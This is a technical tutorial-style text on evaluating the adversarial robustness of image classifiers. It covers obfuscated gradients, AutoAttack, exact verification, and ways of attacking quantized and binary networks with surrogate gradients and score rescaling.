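Some defences make the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues point out that new attacks later broke many defences that had seemed successful when published. One of their examples is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

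A defence can hide gradients by inserting an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. The attacker can then keep the operation in the forward pass and use a substitute derivative in the backward pass. Other defences add random noise or random resizing, which makes the gradient from one pass unreliable for the next. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A long chain of computation can also make the gradient vanish or explode, and the attacker may then have to rewrite the problem in other variables.

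Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test suffers from hidden gradients. Each is a result that a competent gradient attack should not give:

- FGSM succeeds more often than the iterative attack. With enough steps, an iterative attack can reach every image that FGSM can.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has it. The white-box attacker has more information and could always run the other attack as well.
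- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success when the bound is removed altogether. At ε = 255, any image can turn into any other, so every image has an attack unless the network always gives the same answer.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate. A larger ball contains the smaller one, and normally more attacks.

These signs reveal a weak search, whatever its cause. The network in the first one-pixel example has no defence, yet IFGSM finds no attack, while a random sample finds one with probability 1/8. Kurakin and colleagues saw their basic iterative method stop improving at large ε on an undefended classifier. The absence of all five signs also does not prove that the search has found every attack. A tester who started PGD from ten random points in the first example would probably see none of the signs, but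 a similar network with a basin a hundred times smaller would probably pass the same test, although an attack still exists.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein address weak evaluations with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the misclassified point nearest to the original image. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's scores. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

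The attacks in AutoAttack fail for different reasons, so the combination works better than any one of them. Square Attack, for example, needs no gradient, so hidden gradients don't affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all cases but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Most of the original evaluations had therefore missed adversarial examples that a standard tool could find. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, and comparing it with other attacks can't reveal how many they all miss.

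### PGD against exact search

An exact search checks both states of each ReLU. The first one-pixel example has only one ReLU. If it is off, x is at least −0.5 and the margin is 1 − 0.5x, which has a minimum of 0.5. If it is on, the margin is 3.75 + 5x, which has a minimum of −1.25 at x = −1. Solving these two linear problems finds the attack without a starting point.

Tjeng and colleagues turn the same idea into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input v between the bounds l and u and output w, they introduce a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and require

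w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·a, w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces w = 0, and setting a = 1 forces w = v. Thousands of these variables would have an enormous number of combinations, but a neuron needs one only if its input can change sign within the ball. One of their MNIST networks has 4,804 ReLUs, of which on average only 121 had inputs that could change sign at ε = 0.1. For over 95% of the images, the solver finished without trying both values of any variable.

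They compared this exact search with PGD on networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The table gives the results for one convolutional architecture, trained separately for each ε. All error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The last column, calculated from the others, covers the correctly classified images for which an attack exists and gives the share where PGD failed to find one.

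| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Although PGD overstates robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, it missed about one in nine of the attackable images. At ε = 0.4, it overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points. The solver that produced the exact figures decided every image, and it needed only about ten hours on eight processors to check the full test set at ε = 0.1.

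Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD with one random start almost always succeeded when an attack lay close to the original image. Its success rate dropped sharply when the nearest attack was almost ε away, probably because only a small part of the ball then contains starting points that lead to an attack. In the first one-pixel example, shrinking the ball's radius from 1 to 0.8 reduces the basin from 25% of the interval to 19%.

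More computation narrows the gap between the error rate an attack finds and the verified rate, but doesn't close it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* ran PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts on MNIST at ε = 0.1. On a network trained with interval bounds, PGD gave an error rate of 2.11%, against a verified 2.23%. On one trained with a competing method, the rates were 2.89% and 3.01%. PGD therefore missed at most about 10% of the correctly classified images that can be attacked on the first network, and about 6% on the second. The true shares may be lower, because the verified rates count an image as an error if the solver ran out of time. Both comparisons also treat pixels as real numbers, so some of the missed attacks might fail once the pixels are rounded to values that an image file can store.

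### Planted counterexamples

A strong attack can miss adversarial inputs that are known to exist. To catch bugs in verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with such inputs hidden in them. They wanted inputs that a verifier couldn't find with a quick PGD run before starting its proof.

They worked as follows:

1. Generate random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and give each one a label.
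2. For half of the inputs, pick a random point that lies between 98% and 100% of ε away in every coordinate.
3. Train the network to misclassify that point, but only by a small margin.
4. At the same time, train it to classify everything that PGD finds in the ball correctly. The training keeps up to 300 recent PGD results for each input, because otherwise fixing one attack tends to bring back another.
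5. Attack the finished network with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. Discard every input on which any of these succeeds.

Of 260 attacks planted in 26 networks, 206 survived the last step. PGD made up to five million steps per input and found none of them, although the inputs are tiny and the planted points lie near corners of the ball, where sign steps tend to end up. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the target was narrow and therefore hard to hit. With ε at 0.5 and 0.2, moving the planted point by an average of only 0.0003 and 0.0007, respectively, restored the correct answer.

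The 206 cases don't show how often these searches miss attacks on ordinary networks, because the networks were trained to hide the attacks and the selection removed every case where PGD or AutoAttack found one. Attacks this narrow might also disappear on stored images, because neighbouring grey levels would be 0.008 apart if 256 levels covered the range from −1 to 1. But the experiment does show that adding restarts doesn't make a failed search as good as a proof.

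A version of this benchmark appears in the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every case that year had an attack, so any verdict of "robust" probably meant a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60 new cases, 14 of which several tools proved robust. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found attacks in 45 of the other 46, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, in 39. No other tool found attacks in more than 14, and two found none. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool, but Vibecheck comes from a different group.

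The tools' results were much closer on ordinary trained networks. SuperSimple, which found none of the planted attacks, found 33 attacks on the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, as many as any other entrant. On the networks for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it found 35, against 39 for the best tool. It proved no image robust on either benchmark. The best tools left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases and 22 of the 200 TinyImageNet cases undecided, and some of these may contain attacks that every entrant missed.

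### Why no fast attack can be complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an attack in a given ball is NP-complete, a result that Giacobbe and colleagues credit to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues on the verifier Reluplex. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check, and an attack takes only one forward pass to check. "Complete" here means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a fast method for finding attacks would solve all of them. (This use of the word has nothing to do with complete verifiers.)

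The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark shows how such a translation can work. It starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Let every variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A single neuron can check the condition just given:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

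For inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. The second output has to rule out values between 0 and 1. The expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum of these expressions over all variables is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. Finding a point in the box where the first output is at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. A formula with v variables and c conditions needs only one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

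IFGSM makes only a fixed number of passes through the network. If it found every attack, it would solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, IFGSM must miss attacks on some networks, whatever its step size or loss function. Under a similar and equally common assumption, this is also true of IFGSM with random starts.

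The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't give a miss rate for any particular network. The competition's 100 SAT ReLU cases have at most 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. Eight tools found all 50 attacks.

### How far exact answers reach

A complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete in practice, because it can stop without an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment in which α,β-CROWN checked six networks on 10,000 images each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks and was highest for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, which is only two grey levels. All six networks had been trained in a way that makes proofs easier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026)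 still describes a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully check and those in use, except in fields such as avionics that deliberately keep their models small.

A finished proof may also be wrong, because a verifier that is sound in theory can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, wrongly reported proofs of robustness for inputs with planted attacks. Both relied on a library that assumed two settings of one layer type always had the same value. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. An attack is easier to trust because anyone can check it by running the network.

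Floating-point arithmetic creates another problem, because most verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference by deliberately altering an MNIST network. One altered version classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The leading verifiers did not cover all the ways these networks can behave when deployed. This problem is easier to avoid with integer networks, because a verifier can reproduce their arithmetic bit for bit.

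## How to attack a network that computes in integers

IFGSM depends on the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in an integer network. Each neuron rounds its sum down to a whole number, and this rounding function has a slope of zero except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the operations between a pixel and the loss, so a single zero makes the product zero. Since sign(0) = 0, the update changes no pixel, and the attack returns the original image after any number of steps.

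A tester who overlooks this will report that the attack doesn't change the network's answer at any ε. The tester can detect the problem before the first step by counting the pixels with a nonzero gradient.

Researchers who train networks met the same difficulty long ago. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that researchers replaced hard-threshold neurons with smooth ones because gradient-based learning is impractical on a function that is mostly flat. An attacker can take the gradient from a different network, replace the derivative of rounding with another, or measure slopes by running the integer network.

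### Attacking the floating-point parent

The floating-point parent has ordinary gradients, and its integer version usually gives the same answers. An attack by transfer uses this similarity:

1. Run IFGSM or PGD on the parent, within the ball around the original image.
2. Round the result to whole grey levels and clip it to the ball again.
3. Run the integer network on the rounded image, and count a success only if that network misclassifies it.

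The search shouldn't stop at the first image that fools the parent. That image may lie only just across the parent's decision boundary, and the integer network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Further steps can make the parent's margin more negative, so that the image is more likely to fool the integer network too. Every intermediate image can also be tested on the integer network with a single forward pass. Some attacks will still fail. Giacobbe and colleagues found that 6% to 20% of the attacks on a parent didn't fool its 6-bit to 10-bit versions.

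A tester who doesn't have the parent can train a substitute. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) did this in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* for networks whose hidden weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They trained a substitute with 200 hidden neurons on 150 MNIST images, using labels from the target network. They then shifted the images in the directions that changed the substitute's output most, added the new images to the training set, and trained again, six times in all. Finally, they ran FGSM on the substitute and tested the resulting images on the target.

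At ε = 0.3, these transfer attacks left plain binary networks with 39% to 55% accuracy, depending on their size. FGSM with full access to the same kinds of network left them with 59% to 78%. A transfer attack is therefore worth running even when the tester has full access to the integer network.

### Replacing the derivative of rounding

The alternative is to keep the integer arithmetic in the forward pass and change only the backward pass. To do this, the attacker must simulate the integer network in software that can compute gradients, which normally uses floating point.

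The simulation can still be exact. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴. The product of two signed 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 2¹⁴, so a neuron can add 1,024 such products without rounding error. Wider layers can use 64-bit numbers, which are exact up to 2⁵³. Dividing the sum by 2^F and rounding down then gives the same integer as the arithmetic shift. To check the simulation, the tester can compare all its scores with those of the deployed network on a few hundred images. If any score differs, the simulation probably has the wrong rounding rule.

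For the backward pass, the tester chooses a surrogate gradient, a made-up derivative that stands in for the zero one. The usual choice is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged and so gives it a derivative of 1. In code, if v is the value before rounding, the rounded value is

v + stop(⌊v⌋ − v),

where ⌊v⌋ is v rounded down and "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. For v = 3.75, the forward pass computes 3.75 + (3 − 3.75) = 3, exactly as the device does. In the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing, and the derivative of the remaining v is 1.

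*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this construction to optimise simulations of random, discrete reactions. It acknowledges that the gradient is biased, or systematically different from the true one, but argues that optimisation needs only a useful direction. IFGSM needs even less, because it uses only the gradient's signs. But Bengio and colleagues, who credit the estimator to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, point out that the estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but not necessarily through several.

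Some papers use "straight-through" differently. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reserves the term for an estimator derived from a probability model of random binary neurons, and treats the version with a constant derivative as one surrogate among many. A description of an attack should therefore give the derivative as well as the estimator's name.

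Only the rounding needs a surrogate derivative. Multiplication, addition and the clamp keep their true derivatives. The clamp's derivative is 1 between its two limits and 0 outside them. The backward pass uses the stored weights, such as 0.3125 in place of 0.3, and the integer forward pass determines which neurons are off or at their cap. The surrogate gradient can therefore differ from the parent network's gradient even for the same image.

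### The surrogate slope on one neuron

The neuron from the introduction has a stored weight of 3 and F = 2, so it multiplies its stored input by 3, divides by 4 and rounds down. The surrogate treats the rounding as the identity, which gives a slope of 3/4 = 0.75 everywhere.

| Stored input | Before rounding | Output | True change when the input rises by 1 | Surrogate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
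| 4 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 5.25 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 6 | 0 | 0.75 |

The surrogate slope never equals the true change at a single step, which is always 0 or 1. But it equals the average change from 4 to 8, where the output rises by 3 over four steps, or 0.75 per step. If the attack is trying to raise the output, the surrogate slope moves the input from 4 to 5, where the output stays the same, and then to 6, where it rises. An attack using the true derivative would have left the input at 4.

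Rounding to the nearest integer would put the flat stair between 6 and 7, but the surrogate slope would still be 0.75. A wrong rounding rule in the simulation therefore changes the scores but not the surrogate derivative of the rounding step. With many neurons, the errors can add up and give the gradient the wrong sign.

### Networks with sign activations

With one bit, each neuron outputs +1 if its sum r is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Passing the gradient straight through is a poor approximation when r is far from zero, because no small change to the image will flip the neuron's output.

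Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, therefore clip the estimator. If g is the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, the gradient with respect to r is

g if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is the true derivative of a different function, the "hard tanh", which equals r between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Hubara and colleagues justify the replacement by imagining a neuron that chooses its output at random. When r is between −1 and 1, the neuron outputs +1 with probability (r + 1)/2 and −1 the rest of the time. Outside that range, it always outputs the sign of r. Its average output is therefore the hard tanh of r. For example, at r = 0.4 it outputs +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.4. The next layer adds up many such outputs, and in a wide layer the random deviations should mostly cancel, so Hubara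 and colleagues differentiate the average and ignore the noise.

They found that leaving out the clipping made training significantly worse. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) had already given the same rule, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it.

These papers use the estimator to train networks, but an attack's backward pass is almost the same. In the training algorithm of Hubara and colleagues, the forward pass converts each hidden layer's outputs to +1 or −1, and the backward pass carries real-valued gradients through the binary weights. An attack only has to continue that pass to the pixels.

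A surrogate that helps training isn't necessarily the best one for an attack. With the hard tanh, a neuron at r = 1.7 passes no gradient, while the smooth tanh has derivative 1 − tanh²(r), which is about 0.13 there. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that switching from hard to smooth tanh raised the success rate of PGD on a small convolutional network from 19.82% to 23.25%. The switch changed only the attack's backward pass, so the network was already vulnerable to the extra attacks. The paper then uses 1 − tanh²(αr), where α controls how quickly the gradient fades as r moves away from zero. A tester can try several values of α and keep every successful attack.

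An integer network stores its final scores multiplied by 2^F, so the tester has to divide them by 2^F before applying softmax. Otherwise, the cross-entropy gradient can almost disappear, as it does for any very confident network.

### Measuring slopes with queries

If the tester can't simulate the network, or doesn't trust the surrogate, the deployed network can provide slopes directly. The finite-difference method changes one pixel at a time and records the loss L:

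slope for pixel i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and h is the size of the change. An MNIST image needs 2 × 784 = 1,568 forward passes for one gradient, against a single forward and backward pass with a surrogate. A hundred steps would take 156,800 forward passes for each image.

A cheaper method, known as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), changes all the pixels at once by a random amount z:

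slope for pixel i ≈ (L(x + z) − L(x − z)) / 2zᵢ.

This takes two forward passes, however many pixels there are. For stored images, a convenient choice is to set each zᵢ to +1 or −1 grey level at random. A single estimate then has the same size for every pixel, and following its signs moves the image towards x + z or x − z, whichever has the higher loss. Finding out which pixels matter, and in which direction, requires averaging the estimates over many random draws.

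Both methods need a sensible step size. Bengio and colleagues explain that the random-perturbation estimate becomes unbiased only as the perturbations shrink towards zero. But very small perturbations don't change an integer network's output, which brings back the original problem. In the one-neuron example, raising the input from 4 to 5 gives a measured slope of 0, while raising it from 4 to 8 gives 3/4. A larger step can cross the flat stretches, but it averages over a wider region, which may hide a local change.

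Some searches need no slope at all. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* describes one that works directly on whole grey levels and uses only the network's class probabilities:

1. Draw random whole-number changes within ±ε for every pixel.
2. Rank the resulting images by how close they come to a wrong answer.
3. Pick one of the best images and a few pixels at random. For each pixel, narrow the allowed range on the side where most of the worse images lie.
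4. Draw new values for those pixels from the narrower ranges, and return to step 2 with the best images found so far.

In one example, with ε at 20 grey levels, the search took 388 rounds to get an image of a flamingo classified as a "hook". It succeeded on almost all the test images from MNIST and ImageNet, but the target networks computed in floating point. On a low-bit network, many candidates may get identical scores, which would make the ranking less informative.

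Every queried image inside the ball is also a possible attack, so the tester should check the network's answer as well as the loss.

### Staying on whole grey levels

Rounding the input can stop an attack even when the gradient is good. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, ε is 2 and the step size α is 0.2. If the code rounds after every step, the pixel goes to 100.2 and back to 100, however often the attack repeats the step. Any step below half a grey level disappears this way. Rounding enlarges a step of 0.6 to a full level each time. With a step of exactly 0.5, the result depends on how the software rounds ties. Many libraries round them to the nearest even number, so a pixel at 100 stays at 100, while one at 101 moves to 102 and then stops.

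One solution is to update an unrounded copy of the image and give the network a rounded copy at each step. The unrounded pixel then moves through 100.2, 100.4 and 100.6, and the network receives 101 from the third step on. This applies the straight-through estimator to the input, because the forward pass uses the rounded pixel and the update ignores the rounding.

1. Set the unrounded copy u to the original image or to a random point in the ball.
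2. Round u to whole grey levels and clip it to the ball, giving the image q.
3. Run the simulated integer network on q. If it misclassifies q, run the deployed network on q as well, and stop if that also gives a wrong answer.
4. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, using the surrogate derivative wherever the network rounds.
5. Move every pixel of u by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clip u to the ball, and return to step 2.

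With α = 1 and a starting image of whole grey levels, u and q are always equal, so one copy is enough.

It is riskier to run the attack entirely on real-valued pixels and round only once, at the end. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* measured how much this rounding weakened the attacks from 20 published tools. The table shows four of these tools, tested on the same 100 ImageNet images but not all on the same network.

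| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (IFGSM) | 100% | 100% |
| NES-PGD, which estimates gradients by queries | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 10% |

Some attacks from 14 of the 20 tools failed after rounding, and for eight tools more than half did. None of IFGSM's failed, because it changed pixels by whole grey levels. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack try to make the smallest possible change, so they tend to end just across the decision boundary, where moving each pixel by a fraction of a level can restore the right answer. IFGSM had the same problem in Foolbox, a popular attack library, which by default followed the attack with a search back towards the original image for the exact boundary. After rounding, 90% of those attacks failed.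 A tester who only needs to know whether an attack exists in the ball should turn this search off.

The study recommends counting an attack as successful only if it still works when the image's pixel values are whole numbers. It also found many bug reports from users asking why their adversarial images stopped working once saved. The safest check is to save each candidate image in a lossless format, load it again and run the deployed network on it.

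An attack can still go wrong if its step size is in the wrong units. The same study lists three common ways of converting a grey level i to a network input: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus an average. A step of 0.01 in the network's units is 2.55 grey levels in the first case, 1.275 in the second and 0.01 in the third. It's easier to do all the steps and clipping in grey levels and treat the conversion as the network's first layer. ε should also be a whole number of grey levels. Rounding made a few FGSM attacks fail at ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, but none at ε = 76/255.

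The network may also store its input more coarsely than the image file does. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and F = 4, one step of the stored input covers about 16 grey levels. If the network rounds to the nearest step, a black pixel must change by about eight levels before the stored value changes. At ε = 2, no change to the black or white pixels of an MNIST digit could have any effect. Giacobbe and colleagues avoided this by keeping the input at 8 bits in all their networks, whatever the precision of the other layers.

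### Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues' experiments

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) applied IFGSM to networks quantized to several bit widths. They used two image classifiers, LeNet5 (431,000 parameters, 99.36% accuracy on MNIST) and CifarNet (1.3 million parameters, 85.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10). They converted the weights and activations to fixed-point numbers and retrained the networks at each width. The 4-bit numbers had one integer bit and three fractional bits, the 8-bit numbers had two and six, and all other widths had four integer bits. They ran IFGSM for 12 iterations with ε = 0.02 on both networks.

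They compared three scenarios:

- The attacker makes adversarial examples on a compressed network and uses them on the same network, for instance after buying a device and extracting its classifier.
- The attacker makes them on the floating-point parent, which may be public, and uses them on the compressed networks.
- The attacker makes them on a compressed network and uses them on the hidden parent.

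Zhao and colleagues plot the results by bit width without giving exact figures. Above 8 bits, width hardly affected the attacks' success in any of the three scenarios. At lower widths, IFGSM became somewhat less effective in all three, but they call the protection only marginal. They conclude that attacks on a compressed network may transfer fairly easily to its parent, and from there to the firm's other products.

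They attribute the small loss of effectiveness mainly to having fewer integer bits. This lowers the maximum value, so more weights and activations reach it, and weights that differ in the parent become equal in the quantized network. An attack based on one network may then change the wrong pixels for the other. Their data can't fully separate this effect from that of coarser rounding, because going from 8 bits to 4 halves the number of both integer and fractional bits. Retraining may also have changed the networks in ways unrelated to number formats. They used one fixed setting for each attack and network, so a better-tuned IFGSM might have removed some of the apparent protection.

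Two of the three scenarios need gradients from the quantized network, but the paper doesn't say how these were computed through the rounding. The retraining software presumably used a surrogate derivative for the rounding, and the attacks may have used the same one. Without knowing this, we can't tell whether IFGSM did worse at 4 bits because fewer successful attacks existed or because its gradient was poorer.

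The size of the allowed change is also unclear. The printed algorithm moves every pixel by ε at each iteration and then clips. According to the text, clipping keeps the image within ε "of the previous iteration". Zhao and colleagues used the same words in the 2019 conference version. If this wording is taken literally, clipping has no effect, because each step moves a pixel by only ε. Twelve steps could then change a pixel by 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is 61 grey levels instead of 5.

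The wording may be a slip. The algorithm's notation comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who clip around the original image, and the paper says elsewhere that perturbations "stayed within the expected range". But the paper also lists ε = 10 on LeNet5 for a variant of IFGSM that omits the sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 10 would contain every possible image, so ε must have multiplied the gradient in that variant. It is unclear from the paper which meaning ε had in the main experiments.

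The two readings imply opposite errors in the measured robustness. If the total change could reach 0.24, many of the successes may lie outside the ball of radius 0.02, which would make the networks more robust at that radius than the curves suggest. If the code clipped around the original image, the attacks were valid, but the search was coarse and may have missed others that would have succeeded. A step as long as the radius moves a pixel straight to the edge of the ball, and later steps can only move it between the two edges and its original value. At ε = 2 grey levels, such a search would never try a change of one level unless the pixel had reached black or white.

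Giacobbe and colleagues cite this paper as the source of IFGSM for quantized networks, so the ambiguity can affect later work. Anyone who implements the printed algorithm should clip around the original image and choose α separately from ε.

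## How quantization makes the attack miss more

A surrogate derivative gives IFGSM a gradient to follow through an integer network, but the search can still miss attacks that it would have found in floating point. The network's scores can be so far apart that the gradient vanishes in the softmax. The surrogate gradient can also point away from an attack, because the real function is a step function. Rounding also creates attacks that don't exist in the original floating-point network, and that network's gradient may not lead to them.

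### Scores that are too far apart

Suppose the correct class scores 120 higher than the only other class. The other class's probability is e⁻¹²⁰, about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit floating point stores as zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and IFGSM doesn't change the input. Dividing both scores by 20 reduces the gap to 6 and raises the other class's probability to about 0.0025. The predicted class stays the same, so any attack that succeeds on the rescaled network also succeeds on the original.

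Low-bit networks easily produce gaps of this size. A final neuron that adds 256 products, each +1 or −1, can return scores from −256 to 256. In a fixed-point network with F = 4, a modest gap of 7.5 becomes 120 if the tester forgets to divide the stored scores by 16. Galloway and colleagues found that the scores of a plain binary network were about four times as large as those of the floating-point version. They compare the effect to defensive distillation, a broken defence that trains a network on divided scores and then deploys it without the division.

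They also trained binary networks with a small learned scaling factor in the hidden layers, which brings the scores back to a normal size. The table shows the share of MNIST images that their largest networks still classified correctly under FGSM.

| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 74% | 34% | 17% |
| Plain binary | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| Binary with scaling factor | 73% | 37% | 16% |

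FGSM worked as well against the scaled network as against the floating-point network, even though the scaled network's hidden layers are just as binary as the plain network's. So most of the plain network's apparent resistance probably came from the size of its scores.

### Gupta and Ajanthan's temperature scaling

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) rescaled the scores of networks that were already trained. They first ran ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of two grey levels at ε = 8. Some of their networks had only binary weights, while others also had binary activations. PGD almost always broke the floating-point versions but often failed on the binary ones, even with 20 random starts.

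Gupta and Ajanthan then looked for the signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed. More iterations didn't make PGD stronger on the binary networks, and attacks made on a floating-point network worked better than attacks that used the binary network's own gradient, both suggesting hidden gradients. But raising ε increased the success rate, as it would if the gradients weren't hidden, so a tester who checked only ε would have missed the problem. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this increase to the random start.

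To locate the fault, they split the gradient into factors. If β is the number that multiplies the scores, the gradient of the loss is

β · (p(β) − y) · J,

where p(β) is the list of class probabilities after scaling, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. J is the Jacobian, a table that gives the rate at which each score changes with each pixel. A large β makes the network so confident that p equals y and the middle factor is zero. With β at zero the whole product is zero. The useful values lie in between.

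The choice of β affects IFGSM mainly by changing p, which determines whether the gradient rounds to zero and how much weight each wrong class gets. The factor of β in front of the gradient has little direct effect, because multiplying every component by the same positive number doesn't change their signs.

Gupta and Ajanthan give two rules for choosing β. The first, network Jacobian scaling, works as follows:

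1. Compute the singular values of J, the factors by which it stretches changes to the image in different directions, on 100 random test images.
2. Set β to 1 divided by their mean, so that the scaled Jacobian has a mean stretch of 1. The mean was 35 for a ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8 for the floating-point version.
3. Make sure that the correct class's probability stays at least ρ below 1, with ρ = 0.01 in their experiments.

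With d classes and a gap of γ between the highest and the lowest score, the third condition holds whenever

β < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ) / γ.

For ten classes and a gap of 120, the limit is 6.79/120, or about 0.057, so the tester would have to divide the scores by at least 18.

The other rule, Hessian norm scaling, needs no ρ. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its norm measures how strongly the gradient responds to a small change in the image. The attack tries 100 values of β for each image, picks the one with the largest norm and keeps it for the whole run. For a ReLU network with two classes, the norm is proportional to β²·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It peaks when the scaled gap is about 2.4, whatever the original gap, so a gap of 120 would have to be divided by 50.

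Neither rule costs much. One FGSM image took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian rule and 0.093 with the Hessian rule.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly. The last column uses the Jacobian rule, and the Hessian rule's results differ by at most 0.01 percentage points.

| Network | Binary parts | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD, 1 start |
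|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | None | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

On the fully binary VGG-16, PGD with one start succeeded on 13% of the correctly classified images, and rescaling raised this to more than 99.9%. Three other architectures with binary weights kept between 9% and 43% accuracy under plain PGD and 0% under the rescaled attack. On CIFAR-100, at ε = 4, rescaling reduced accuracy, which had ranged from 1.4% to 25.7%, to at most 2.7%.

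Gradient components that are exactly zero explain only part of why the attack misses more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the vector of gradient signs has a length of √3072, about 55.4, when no component is zero. Over 500 images, the average length was 43.9 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights, and rescaling raised it to the maximum. For the fully binary ResNet-18, the average was already at the maximum, yet rescaling still reduced accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. Its gradient before rescaling was probably nonzero but pointed in a poor direction, which can happen once the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1.

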